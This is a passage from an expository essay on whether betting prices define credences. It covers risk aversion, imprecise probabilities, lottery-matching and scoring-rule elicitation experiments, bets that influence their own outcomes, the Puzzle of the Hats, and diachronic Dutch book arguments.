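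This result is a serious problem for the claim that prices define credences. It is less of a problem for Eriksson and Hájek, who can say that Dana and Yuki have different credences even though their bets don't reveal the difference. But they need to explain how anyone could discover that difference.

### Buying prices and selling prices

So far, Carla and Dana have each had a single price for both buying and selling a bet. The betting interpretation that Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe requires everyone to have such a price, but many people don't.

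Someone with $100, logarithmic utility and a credence of 1/2 in heads will pay at most $38.20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin lands heads, and will sell one for no less than $61.80. Between those prices they prefer not to bet. If the ticket pays only $1, the same person, with the same credence, will buy at up to 49.9 cents and sell at 50.1 cents or more, so the gap almost disappears.

A person's buying and selling prices may also differ because she has no exact credence. Suppose one forecast puts the chance of rain at 40% and another puts it at 70%, and Ana has no idea which is better. She might buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains only for less than 40 cents, and sell one only for more than 70. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such cases in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), in which her highest buying price is her lower probability for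 rain and her lowest selling price is her upper probability.

We can represent Ana's opinion about rain as a set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7. Buying a ticket on rain at price x has an expected value of r − x for each probability r in the set, so buying has positive expected value for every r only if x is below 0.4. Selling does only if x is above 0.7. Her highest price for a ticket on "no rain" is 30 cents, because buying that ticket for 30 cents is equivalent to selling the rain ticket for 70. Her buying prices for the two tickets add up to only 70 cents, but no one can exploit this, because if she bought both she would pay 70 cents and receive a dollar for certain.

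This lets a follower of de Finetti keep defining beliefs by prices, using two prices instead of one. But the definition again has trouble with people like Ben, whose gap comes from his dislike of risk. Reducing the stake can help distinguish the two explanations, because a gap caused by a curved utility function closes as the stake shrinks, while Ana's doesn't.

That test isn't conclusive. Suppose someone dislikes losses twice as much as they like equal gains, whatever the amount. If their credence is 1/2, they will buy a ticket that pays $1 for at most a third of a dollar and sell it for at least two thirds, and the same proportions hold at every stake. A share dealer's buying and selling prices also differ on small trades, partly because the customer may know something the dealer doesn't.

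### Matching a bet with a lottery

One way around these difficulties is not to ask for a price. Offer someone a choice between a ticket that pays $10 if H is true and a lottery that pays $10 with a known chance x, then adjust x until they are indifferent. If their wealth is w whether or not H is true, they are indifferent when

p u(w + 10) + (1 − p) u(w) = x u(w + 10) + (1 − x) u(w)

which simplifies to x = p. The utility function cancels, as long as they would rather have the $10 than not. The person who hates losses also matches the ticket with a 50% lottery, because neither option can lose them any money. Ana, however, may not have a single matching lottery.

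Experimenters often use a version called the stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, or BDM. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, lists several ways of presenting it, including as an auction or a list of choices. A participant names a number x, and a computer then picks a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is above x, the participant gets a lottery with a chance r of winning the prize. Otherwise, they get the ticket on H. Their overall chance of winning is

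px + (1 − x²)/2

which is highest when x = p. With a credence of 0.6, naming 0.6 gives a 68% chance of the prize, and naming 0.5 gives 67.5%. Honesty is the best policy, though only by half a percentage point.

Lottery matching doesn't solve Carla's problem. The lottery might pay out after her crop has failed, when she needs the money most, but a ticket on survival never does. Let Δ₁ be the utility the prize adds if the crop survives, and Δ₀ the utility it adds if the crop fails. The ticket is worth pΔ₁ to her, and the lottery is worth x(pΔ₁ + (1 − p)Δ₀), so she is indifferent when

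x = pΔ₁ / (pΔ₁ + (1 − p)Δ₀)

For a small prize, this is about 1/3, the same as her betting price. The method removes the effect of risk aversion for an agent whose wealth doesn't depend on H, but it still requires the prize to be equally valuable whether H is true or false.

### Scoring rules paid in chances of a prize

A scoring rule with penalties in money has the same weakness as an ordinary bet. Suppose a forecaster who reports q for H receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if H is true and 1 − q² dollars if it is false. A risk-neutral forecaster should still report their credence, but someone whose utility is the square root of the payment, and whose credence is 0.8, does best by reporting about 0.74. Reporting 0.74 instead of 0.8 reduces the payment slightly if H is true and increases it by more if H is false.

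Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster wins if their error is smaller than a randomly generated number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or a penalty. In a common version, they win nothing if the error is too large, and their chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if H is true and 1 − q² if it is false. With credence p, the overall chance is

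1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

which is highest at q = p. There are only two possible payments, so the curve of the utility function between them doesn't matter. Anyone who wants the best chance of the larger prize should report honestly.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found that paying participants in chances led them to respond to a quadratic scoring rule as if their utility were linear. But the rule doesn't help Carla. Maximizing her expected utility gives the same formula for x as above, so she again reports about 1/3.

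Other researchers look for ways to separate utility from belief by testing whether a person's bets are consistent with each other, as in the recent *Management Science* paper *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency*. One of Savage's conditions illustrates the idea. If someone would rather have a $10 prize depend on rain than on snow, they should make the same choice when the prize is $1,000. If they don't, their choices depend on something besides which event they think is more likely.

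Dana passes this test in dollars because she is indifferent between equal dollar prizes on the three exchange rates, whatever their size. She also passes in yen, where she always prefers a ticket on the first state. Comparing the two currencies shows that her choices depend on the kind of prize, but not which kind gives the right credences. In other cases, an agent's bets won't reveal any problem. If someone values every prize twice as much in one state as in the others, their bets will overstate their credence in that state and still be consistent with each other. This follows from the proof that any probability fits the same preferences.

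### How people respond in experiments

The repairs also assume that people understand what is best for them and act on it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this for the scoring rule paid in chances. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, and told them the chance, such as 8 in 10, that the red one had been randomly selected. The students then reported how likely it was that the selected urn was red. Since the students had just been told the answer, the researchers knew what an honest report would be.

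The prize was $8. Some of the students saw how each possible report would affect their chance of winning it with either urn. The last column of this table adds the overall chance when red is 80% likely, which these students had to work out for themselves:

| Reported probability of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
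| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of the true 0.8 is only one percentage point worse overall, but much better if the urn turns out to be blue.

A second group had the same information and a calculator that worked out the overall chance for them. A third group knew that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning, but didn't see any of the numbers. There were about 60 students in each group, and each student reported a starting probability in ten rounds. These are the proportions of reports that differed from the probability the students had been given:

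| Group | All reports | Reports when the chance wasn't 0.5 | Of the latter reports, share that moved toward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the payoff chances | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Also had a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Knew only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

(The last column is a share of all reports, including the honest ones, when the chance wasn't 0.5.) Showing people the incentives made their reports worse. Confusion about the urns can't explain the difference, since all three groups had the same task. The students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport either, so this isn't the problem that payment in chances was meant to solve. Some participants said they chose 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. The calculator's smaller effect suggests that part of the problem was difficulty combining the chances, although its improvement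 over all reports wasn't statistically significant.

In another group, students started without the numbers but saw their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the center. Their work supports the original analysis but doesn't test the finding on new participants.

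The bias can change researchers' conclusions about people. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how confident men and women were in a number-adding competition. Among participants who didn't see the numerical incentives, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. Among those who did see them, the gap was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

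These results are easier to explain if a report measures a credence. The students all heard the same chances, but seeing the payoffs led some to report a different number. If a credence were defined as the number a person gives under a scoring rule, the payoff table would have changed how likely those students thought red was. That is hard to believe of a student who knew the chance was 8 in 10 and chose 50% to secure a good chance of $8 either way.

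*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared these methods with asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. The scoring rule paid in chances produced larger errors than asking did. BDM also did worse than asking, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort than asking. People who were good at reasoning about probability did better under BDM, but not under the scoring rule.

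Although Ramsey turned to bets because he thought introspection was a poor way to measure belief, introspection did best here. But these experiments gave people the information needed to work out the right probability, which a football fan with a vague hunch about tomorrow's match doesn't have. An earlier online study by Burdea and Woon (2022) found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and either of the two incentive schemes. On questions about people's own beliefs, though, participants paid a flat fee were the most likely to answer exactly 50%, which may mean that rewards for accuracy make some people think harder about what they believe.

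## The view that a price follows the credence conditional on the bet taking effect

Paying people in chances of a prize removes the effect of risk aversion, but the bet itself may still change what they believe. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field. A physicist can put a charge in the field and see how strongly the field pushes it, but the new charge may move the charges that produce the field.

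On one view, the price in such cases still equals a credence, but one that is conditional on the bet taking effect, rather than the agent's unconditional credence in what the ticket is about. Someone who sets a price has to consider what will be true if the bet goes ahead, which may differ from what they expect otherwise.

### How a bet can interfere with its own outcome

Elena is 90% sure that she will be asleep by midnight. A friend offers to sell her a ticket that pays $100 if she is. The offer makes her suspect that the friend has heard about a party next door, which lowers her credence to 70%. She also knows that with $100 at stake she would lie awake trying to fall asleep, so if she buys the ticket, she thinks her chance of winning is only 40%. She should therefore pay at most $40 for it.

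Rabinowicz and Eriksson give a formula that covers both changes. Roughly, a bet on A is acceptable to an agent only if its betting quotient is no higher than

P(A would be true if the agent made the bet | the agent has the opportunity to make it)

The condition after the bar lowers Elena's value from 0.9 to 0.7 because the opportunity to bet is evidence against A. The proposition before the bar lowers it further, to 0.4, because betting would make A less likely. If the opportunity is not evidence for or against A and betting wouldn't affect A, the formula gives her plain credence, P(A).

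Elena would sell the same ticket for much less than $40. After selling it, she would want to stay awake, and coffee makes that easy. If her credence in being asleep by midnight would then be 0.05, and she cares only about the money, she expects to gain from selling at any price above $5. So she would take either side of the bet at any price between $5 and $40, which doesn't include $90.

Suspicion of the other bettor has the opposite effect. Suppose Mr B's credence in rain is 0.6, but would fall to 0.5 if a stranger offered to sell him a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and rise to 0.7 if the stranger offered to buy one. He will pay at most 50 cents for the ticket and won't sell one for less than 70 cents. He therefore has no fair price, even though he is risk-neutral and his credence is exact.

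A bookie can create a similar problem without changing Mr B's credence. In another of Rabinowicz and Eriksson's examples, the bookie asks him to agree to a price and reveals only afterwards who is buying. The request isn't evidence for or against rain, so Mr B's credence stays at 0.6. But if he agrees to 60 cents, he should expect a well-informed bookie to choose the winning side. To judge the deal, he needs his credence in rain given that the bookie makes him the buyer, and his credence in rain given that the bookie makes him the seller.

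Sometimes the evidence comes from accepting the bet. Someone may be 90% sure that they aren't a gambler, but only 60% sure if they find themselves accepting a bet on it. Under EDT, the most they should pay for a ticket worth $1 if they aren't a gambler is 60 cents. Under CDT, they can pay up to 90 cents, because a single bet wouldn't turn them into a gambler. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's formula agrees with CDT, since it includes the effects of betting but not the evidence that betting provides. They add that if the person notices while deliberating that they are tempted to accept, the person already has some of the evidence before deciding, so CDT's price drops too.

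### Bets on one's own acts

Betting can affect the outcome most directly when the bet is on something the bettor is about to do. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a theory of decision shouldn't give agents any credences in the acts they are choosing between. One of his reasons is that someone's willingness to bet on their own act depends on how much they stand to gain, not on the odds.

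Rabinowicz's numbers in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* illustrate this. Suppose Mr B can go to a match or stay at home, and prefers staying at home by the equivalent of $4. A ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if he goes would gain him $5, so he should buy it and go. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 if he goes would gain him only $2, so he should refuse it and stay at home. Both tickets have a betting quotient of 2/3. If a single quotient measured his credence that he will go, he should accept both tickets or neither.

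Spohn also argues that credences about one's own acts would play no role in choice, because people choose the act they like best, however likely they think they are to perform it. But we do say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter." Spohn interprets this as a belief that he is unlikely to face circumstances in which wearing shorts would be best, such as someone offering him 1,000 marks to do it.

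His principle also rules out credences in anything that depends on the act. Suppose someone's credence that they will get wet is 0.3, and would be 0.1 if they took an umbrella and 0.5 if they didn't. Then their credence that they will take the umbrella must be

(0.3 − 0.5)/(0.1 − 0.5) = 0.5

If they have no credence in taking the umbrella, they can't have a plain credence in getting wet either.

Isaac Levi reaches the same conclusion as Spohn by a different argument. If going to the match is Mr B's better option, he should be willing to go and also buy a ticket on going, even if the ticket costs as much as it pays, because he will get his money back. Levi concludes that Mr B's betting quotient for going would have to be 1, and his quotient for staying at home 0. But Levi also holds that an act isn't an option for someone who is certain not to do it. Bad choices would then never be options,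 and no one could use a theory of rational choice to advise against them. Levi avoids this result by denying that Mr B has credences in his present options. Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver may want to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes.

Rabinowicz also objects that Spohn's argument proves too much. A large enough prize could change what Mr B does next year as well as what he does today, so the argument would imply that he has no credences in his future acts either. Yet even Levi accepts that people can predict their own later choices. One could save those credences by imagining that Mr B forgets the bet as soon as he makes it, and so can't be influenced by it next year. This wouldn't work for a choice he is making now, because he would have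 no time to forget. But it would be strange to define an ordinary opinion about next year in terms of a bet that he has to forget.

If prices follow conditional credences, Spohn's observation about betting has a simpler explanation. Mr B is almost certain that he would go to the match if he bought the $15 ticket, and that he wouldn't if he bought the $6 ticket. So he has good reason to accept one and refuse the other, whatever his credence that he will go if nobody offers him a bet. On this account, the example shows that his prices don't measure that credence, but it doesn't show that he lacks one.

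### A bet with fake money

Some philosophers, including Bradley and Leitgeb in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, think a suspicious offer doesn't stop a price from matching a credence. On this view, the offer has already changed Mr B's credence by the time he names a price, and the price matches the new credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson disagree, because an observer who offers a bet usually wants to know what the person believed before the offer.

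Bradley and Leitgeb's own example, Forgery, avoids this dispute. Someone tosses a fair coin and, however it lands, offers you a ticket on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, someone has replaced your banknotes and the bookie's with perfect forgeries. You know about this arrangement. Since you would get the offer either way, your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But you shouldn't pay anything for the ticket, because you would lose real money on tails and win only fake money on heads.

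This case needs a more general formula. Let e₁ be the chance that the bet takes effect if A is true, and e₀ the chance that it takes effect if A is false. The expected value of buying a ticket with a $1 stake at price q is

P(A)e₁(1 − q) − P(not-A)e₀q

Setting this to zero gives the fair price:

q = P(A)e₁ / (P(A)e₁ + P(not-A)e₀)

By Bayes' rule, this price is P(A | the bet takes effect). A bet that may not take effect is therefore a kind of called-off bet, and the formula gives its called-off price. In Forgery, e₁ is 0 and e₀ is 1, so the price is 0. The formula for Carla, the farmer, has the same form, with the marginal utility of money in place of the chance that the bet takes effect.

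The name "credence conditional on the bet taking effect" doesn't fit every case. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, mention a bet whose price and stake both double if the bettor loses. If a ticket on heads works this way, the bet always takes effect, so the conditional credence in heads is 1/2. But the buyer gains 1 − q after heads and loses 2q after tails, so the fair quotient is 1/3. The formula still works if e₁ and e₀ stand for the size of the bet after heads and after tails, here 1 and 2, but the result is then a weighted credence rather than an ordinary conditional one.

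Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that credences should not guide a bet if its size or existence depends on the outcome and the bettor doesn't know its size or whether it exists. They use Forgery and a variant in which one offer is a hallucination to argue about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss.

### The Puzzle of the Hats

In Forgery someone tampers with the money, but Bovens and Rabinowicz show that a bet's chance of taking effect can also depend on how other people bet. In their puzzle, Alice, Bob and Carol share all their winnings. In the dark, each gets a black or white hat, and a separate fair coin toss decides the colour of each hat. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own, and the players can't communicate.

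Let A be "the hats are not all the same colour". A is true in six of the eight possible arrangements, so in the dark everyone's credence in A is 3/4. Once the players can see each other's hats, at least one of them always sees two hats of the same colour. For that player, A depends only on the colour of their own hat, so their credence in A is 1/2.

Before the lights come on, a bookie sells the group one ticket on A for $3, which pays $4 if A is true. Afterwards, the bookie offers to buy one such ticket from the group for $2. If several players step forward to sell it, the bookie picks one at random. Both prices match the players' credences, but together they seem to guarantee a loss:

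| | Hats differ | All one colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought for $3 | +$1 | −$3 |
| Ticket sold for $2 | −$2 | +$2 |
| Group's total | −$1 | −$1 |

Should a player who sees two matching hats sell? Suppose Alice does, and she expects the others to step forward whenever they see a matching pair. If the hats differ, she is the only one who sees such a pair. If they are all one colour, everyone does. Each possibility has a credence of 1/2:

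| | Hats differ | All one colour | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steps forward | −$2 | +$2 | $0 |
| Alice holds back | $0 | +$2 | +$1 |

She does better by not selling. If the sale is good, Bob or Carol will make it anyway, and if it is bad, only she can prevent it.

More generally, suppose each of the others steps forward with probability p after seeing a matching pair. Stepping forward is still worth nothing to Alice on average. If she holds back, the group earns $2 when the hats are all one colour and at least one of the others steps forward, so holding back is worth

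½ × 2 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = 2p − p²

This is positive unless p is zero. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The players have no way to agree on different roles, so Bovens and Rabinowicz look for an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. In the only such equilibrium, nobody sells, so the bookie never completes the Dutch book.

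Why isn't $2 a good price for a ticket that Alice thinks has an even chance of winning? Suppose everyone who sees a matching pair steps forward. Alice is then certain to make the sale if the hats differ, but has only a 1/3 chance if they are all one colour. Her credence in A, given that the bookie would choose her, is

(1 × ½)/(1 × ½ + ⅓ × ½) = 3/4

If each player kept their own winnings, Alice would need $3 for the ticket to break even.

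This calculation shows that the players can't all sell at a price that matches their credence. Bovens and Rabinowicz acknowledge that it doesn't describe the equilibrium. If nobody else steps forward, Alice would make the sale whatever color the hats are, and $2 is a fair price, so she has no reason either to sell or to refuse.

A different conditional credence does give the equilibrium. Because Alice cares about the group's total, her choice matters only if nobody else would make the sale. This is certain if the hats differ and has probability (1 − p)² if they are all one colour. Her credence in A, given that her choice matters, is therefore

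1/(1 + (1 − p)²)

At a price of $2, the quotient is 1/2, and the two are equal only when p is zero.

### A better price for the ticket

The bookie can raise the offer to $8/3, about $2.67, and still make 33 cents for certain if someone sells. At that price, everyone holding back can't be an equilibrium, because if the others hold back, selling is worth ½(−4/3) + ½(8/3), or 67 cents, to a player who sees a matching pair. Everyone stepping forward can't be an equilibrium either, because Alice could then double the group's expected gain, as she sees it, by holding back.

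The best arrangement is to choose one player in advance, who sells after seeing a matching pair while the others hold back. Without a chance to agree on this, the players have to randomize. The quotient is now 2/3, so setting it equal to the credence above gives

(1 − p)² = 1/2

and p is about 0.29. These are the group's expected payoffs from the sale, judged before the lights come on:

| What players do after seeing a matching pair | Chance of a sale if hats differ | Chance of a sale if all one colour | Payoff ex ante |
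|---|---|---|---|
| All step forward | 1 | 1 | −$0.333 |
| Only the chosen player steps forward | 1/3 | 1 | +$0.333 |
| Each steps forward with probability 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.646 | +$0.138 |

Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the chosen player's role to resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it.

Alice's view after seeing a matching pair is a poor guide to these payoffs. She then expects 67 cents for the group whether all three step forward or all three randomize. But before the lights come on, the first arrangement has an expected loss and the second an expected gain. The difference arises because she thinks the hats are three times as likely to differ as to match before she sees the pair, but equally likely to differ or match afterward. When the hats differ, Bob or Carol sees the matching pair two times out of three.

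Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, treats the players as making a single decision, because equally rational people in the same position will choose alike. He thinks they should insist on odds of 3 to 1, which makes the lowest price for the ticket $3. That is correct if they must either all sell or all refuse, since selling at price x is then worth ¾(x − 4) + ¼x, or x − 3, ex ante. But if they can randomize, they can expect to gain at any price above $2. At $8/3, their expected payoff is

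−p + ⅔(1 − (1 − p)³)

which is highest when (1 − p)² is 1/2. So the equilibrium is also the best policy for them to share if they all have to follow the same one.

### Votes that matter only when others disagree

Committee votes can have the same structure. In another example from Bovens and Rabinowicz, members of an expedition search a rainforest for okapis, which are hard to find but easy to recognize, and then vote on whether okapis live there. A majority for "yes" funds a study. Funding it does as much good if there are okapis as harm if there aren't. How should a member who saw nothing vote?

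Suppose there are three members and okapis are as likely to be present as not. Each member has a 40% chance of a sighting if they are present, and a 5% chance of a mistaken one if they aren't. A member who saw nothing has a credence of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.95), or about 0.39, that there are okapis, so an honest vote is "no". But the vote matters only if the other two disagree. If they vote honestly, one of them must have had a sighting, and the credence rises to

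(0.6 × 0.48)/(0.6 × 0.48 + 0.95 × 0.095) ≈ 0.76

where 0.48 and 0.095 are the chances that exactly one of the two has a sighting. The member should therefore vote "yes". But if everyone votes "yes" regardless, their votes say nothing about okapis. With these numbers, the equilibrium is for members who saw nothing to vote "yes" about 15% of the time.

Changing the voting rule can make it best for members to vote honestly. If a single "yes" is enough to release the money, a member who saw nothing decides the outcome only when the other two vote "no". The member's credence in okapis, given those votes, is about 0.20, so the honest vote, "no", is also the best one. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that jurors voting on a defendant's guilt face the same problem. A member's vote, like Alice's offer to sell, depends on what is probably true if it makes a difference, so nobody can read the member's opinion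 directly from it.

### Can the right conditional credence save the betting definition?

A follower of de Finetti might welcome these results. If a price equals the agent's credence conditional on the bet taking effect, then prices seem to depart from credences only when they are compared with unconditional credences. De Finetti already used called-off bets to measure conditional credences.

This is a problem because he also wanted to define plain credences. If Mr B will pay only 50 cents for a ticket on rain because he distrusts the seller, an observer can't recover his original credence of 0.6 without knowing how much the offer changed his mind. In the forgery case, an observer can learn nothing from the fair price about the bettor's credence in heads, because the price is zero whether that credence is 0.1 or 0.9.

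Richard Jeffrey thought that bets merely measure credences, and he compared bets to thermometers, which are reliable within a certain range of temperatures. Rabinowicz and Eriksson doubt that bets have a similar range. The problem with falling asleep affects only events that the bettor can influence, but an offer from someone who may know more could be evidence about almost anything.

Having a machine generate offers at random might help, since the offers wouldn't reflect inside information. But this wouldn't stop the bet from keeping Elena awake. Sebastian Enqvist suggested a more radical solution, in which a duplicate of Elena in another possible world bets on what happens in ours. The duplicate's bet couldn't keep Elena awake, but the opportunity to make it might still be evidence about her night. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also ask what such bets would explain, since we would have to design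 them to match credences we already understand in some other way.

Another defence treats a credence as a disposition that the offer of a bet destroys. Philosophers have described an electrical wire that would conduct when touched if a circuit breaker didn't cut the current at the first touch. It seems right to say the wire can conduct, although no test would show it. Perhaps Mr B is likewise disposed to pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain until someone offers him one. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this defence attractive, but they doubt that a disposition exists if tests routinely interfere with it. Such a disposition would also be no use to an observer, because it disappears whenever someone tests it.

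They suggest instead that a credence is an internal state that both keeps track of what is true and guides action. On this view, a price depends on the credence in A together with beliefs about the offer, the other bettors and the effects of betting. This fits the calculations in Forgery and the Puzzle of the Hats, which all derive the price from a plain credence of 1/2. Rees considers basing decision theory on betting odds instead, but objects that people have no direct access to the right odds and have to calculate them from their credences or work backwards from whichever decision pays best.

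## From a conditional bet made today to a price quoted after the evidence

Before the draw from the urn, Ana quoted 90 cents for the called-off ticket on tails, but after seeing a red ball she quoted 70 cents for an ordinary ticket on tails. This doesn't violate the ratio rule for called-off prices, which applies only to prices quoted at the same time.

A called-off bet fixes the price of one ticket. It doesn't commit Ana to quoting the same price for another ticket after the draw, just as reserving a hotel room for March at today's rate doesn't commit someone to paying that rate for a second room in March. If Ana ought to quote 90 cents after a red ball, there must be some further reason. One proposed reason is that quoting any other price exposes her to a certain loss. Another is that any other price has a lower expected value when she chooses her policy before the draw.

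### A sure loss in two stages

David Lewis devised the argument from a certain loss. Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis, and Lewis published his own version in 1999. Mr B's football prices can illustrate the argument. Suppose he has made them coherent by raising his price for "the striker plays and the team wins" to 30 cents. His credence that the striker will play is 0.5, and his called-off price for a win, given that the striker plays, is 60 cents. But Mr B gets nervous before matches, and if the team sheet shows that the striker is playing, he will quote only 40 cents for a $1 ticket on a win.

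Ms A knows this about him. Before the team sheet comes out, she sells him the called-off ticket for 60 cents. She also sells him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the striker plays. If the striker is on the team sheet, she then pays him 40 cents for a ticket on a win.

| Outcome | Called-off ticket, bought at 60¢ | Ticket on "plays", bought at 10¢ | Ticket on a win, sold later at 40¢ | Mr B's total |
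|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays, team wins | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Plays, team doesn't win | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Doesn't play | 0 | −0.10 | No trade | −0.10 |

If the striker plays, Mr B has bought a ticket for 60 cents and sold an identical one for 40, so he loses 20 cents on the pair. The small ticket on "plays" spreads this loss over all outcomes. Without it, he would lose 20 cents if the striker played and break even otherwise.

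In general, if c is the called-off price and the price after the evidence, r, is lower, Ms A sells Mr B a ticket that pays c − r if E is true. He then loses P(E)(c − r) whatever happens. If r is higher than c, she reverses the two trades on H and sells him a ticket that pays r − c if E is true. Ana's prices of 0.9 and 0.7 would also cost her 10 cents. *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, by Easwaran and Stern, gives the example of someone who is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land. The called-off price for a landing is then 0.75. If the price falls to 0.5 after the launch, the loss on $100 tickets is $10.

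Mr B is safe from a sure loss if he quotes 0.6 after seeing the striker's name. Any later trade he then accepts has an expected value of at least zero by his posterior, and therefore also by the credences he held before the team sheet came out. The same is true of his earlier bets, so the whole package can't lose in every outcome, because its expected value would then be negative. Brian Skyrms proved this converse in 1987. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends both results to evidence whose prior probability is zero, such as an exact reading on a continuous scale. It also separates the mathematical theorems from the argument that people ought to conditionalize.

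### What the bookie has to know

Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* sets out the assumptions behind Lewis's proof. The possible pieces of evidence form a known partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Mr B and Ms A both become certain of the true one. Mr B has a settled rule for changing his credences, and Ms A knows before the first trade whether his later price will be above or below the called-off price.

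If Ms A knows which way his price will move, she knows which side to take on H. To choose the size of the ticket on "plays", she also needs some idea of how far the price will move. If she knew only that it would fall by at least 10 cents, she could sell him a ticket for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if the striker plays. Because the price actually falls by 20 cents, he would lose 15 cents if the striker played and 5 cents otherwise.

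These assumptions rule out losses that don't show the agent to be incoherent. A bookie who has seen how a coin landed can take money from anyone who hasn't, however sensible their credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, therefore limit the bookie to the agent's evidence and powers of reasoning, and require that the agent be in a position to foresee the loss. A bookie who profits because someone secretly interfered with Mr B's brain overnight hasn't shown that Mr B was incoherent.

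This limits the argument to someone who quotes 0.6 for the called-off ticket while already having a rule that will produce 0.4. Suppose instead that Mr B has no rule for responding to the team sheet, and neither he nor Ms A can predict what he will do. He sees the striker's name, thinks again about the match and decides that 60 cents was far too much. He may lose money by selling his ticket for 40 cents, but sensible people can also lose money when they sell shares after changing their minds. Ms A couldn't have arranged a certain profit in advance, so the argument doesn't show that he did anything wrong.

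In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani think the bookie's knowledge is less of a problem. A bookie could find the right bets by trial and error, and someone in a financial market might buy a losing combination of assets without anyone planning it. That makes the losses more realistic, but the agent couldn't necessarily have foreseen a loss that a bookie discovers by experiment.

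Their main results also show that agents who update by Bayes' rule can't suffer a certain loss of this kind, even if they are wrong about how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. But these agents can still lose money on average. In the urn example, suppose an agent mistakenly thinks that both urns are half red. Their price for tails is then 0.5, both for the called-off bet and after either colour. A bookie who knows what the urns contain can buy a ticket on tails from the agent after a red ball and sell the agent one after a white ball, at 50 cents each time. If the coin landed tails, the agent's average result is 0.9 × (−0.50) + 0.1 × 0.50, a loss of 40 cents, and the average loss is the same if it landed heads. The agent can win on a particular draw, so the loss isn't certain, but both prices are bad even though today's called-off price matches tomorrow's price.

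### Two people with one bank account

A husband's credence in rain is 0.25, and his wife's is 0.5. A bookie offers the husband a bet that wins him $1 if it stays dry and costs him $3 if it rains. The bookie then offers the wife a bet that wins her $2 if it rains and costs her $2 if it stays dry. Each bet is fair by the credence of the person who accepts it, but the couple loses $1 whether or not it rains.

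This is the "Double Agent Dutch Book" from Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). Nobody thinks spouses are irrational for disagreeing about the weather, so Christensen concludes that a sure loss across two sets of credences needn't mean that either set is flawed. He sees no reason to treat one person's credences on two days differently from two people's credences on the same day.

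Darrell Rowbottom replies that a couple with a joint account should talk to each other before placing large bets. Easwaran and Stern generalize this reply to say that people have a reason to make their credences cohere when they share a goal and can coordinate in pursuing it. If one member of the couple in Christensen's example buys strawberries for a picnic dinner while the other buys a roast to eat by the fire, they waste money by failing to coordinate. Two congressmen from the same party have a similar reason to coordinate if their separate gambles on the stock market will hurt the party whichever way the market moves, but a billionaire who supports the party and can't legally discuss strategy with it has no such reason.

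The same condition applies to one person at different times. Mr B has the same money before and after he sees the team sheet, and he remembers his earlier bets, so he usually has a reason to keep his prices consistent. Someone whose values have changed completely, or who can't remember the earlier bets, may not have that reason. Easwaran and Stern therefore accept that conditionalization is not a universal requirement. This concedes a good deal to Christensen, but it explains why most people would find Mr B's pair of prices odder than the couple's disagreement.

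Another gap in the argument matters more for prices. The couple could avoid the loss by agreeing on a price for their joint bets, without changing their minds about the weather. Mr B could do the same by himself. If he is only 40% confident after seeing the team sheet but still quotes 60 cents, as he had planned, Ms A can't carry out her scheme. She profits from a mismatch between his two prices, so the Dutch book bears on his later credence only if his later price follows that credence. Easwaran and Stern discuss a similar distinction between the "institutional credences" a group uses to make plans and the private ones its members keep, although they doubt that the two are as distinct as they seem.

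### When a loss counts as certain

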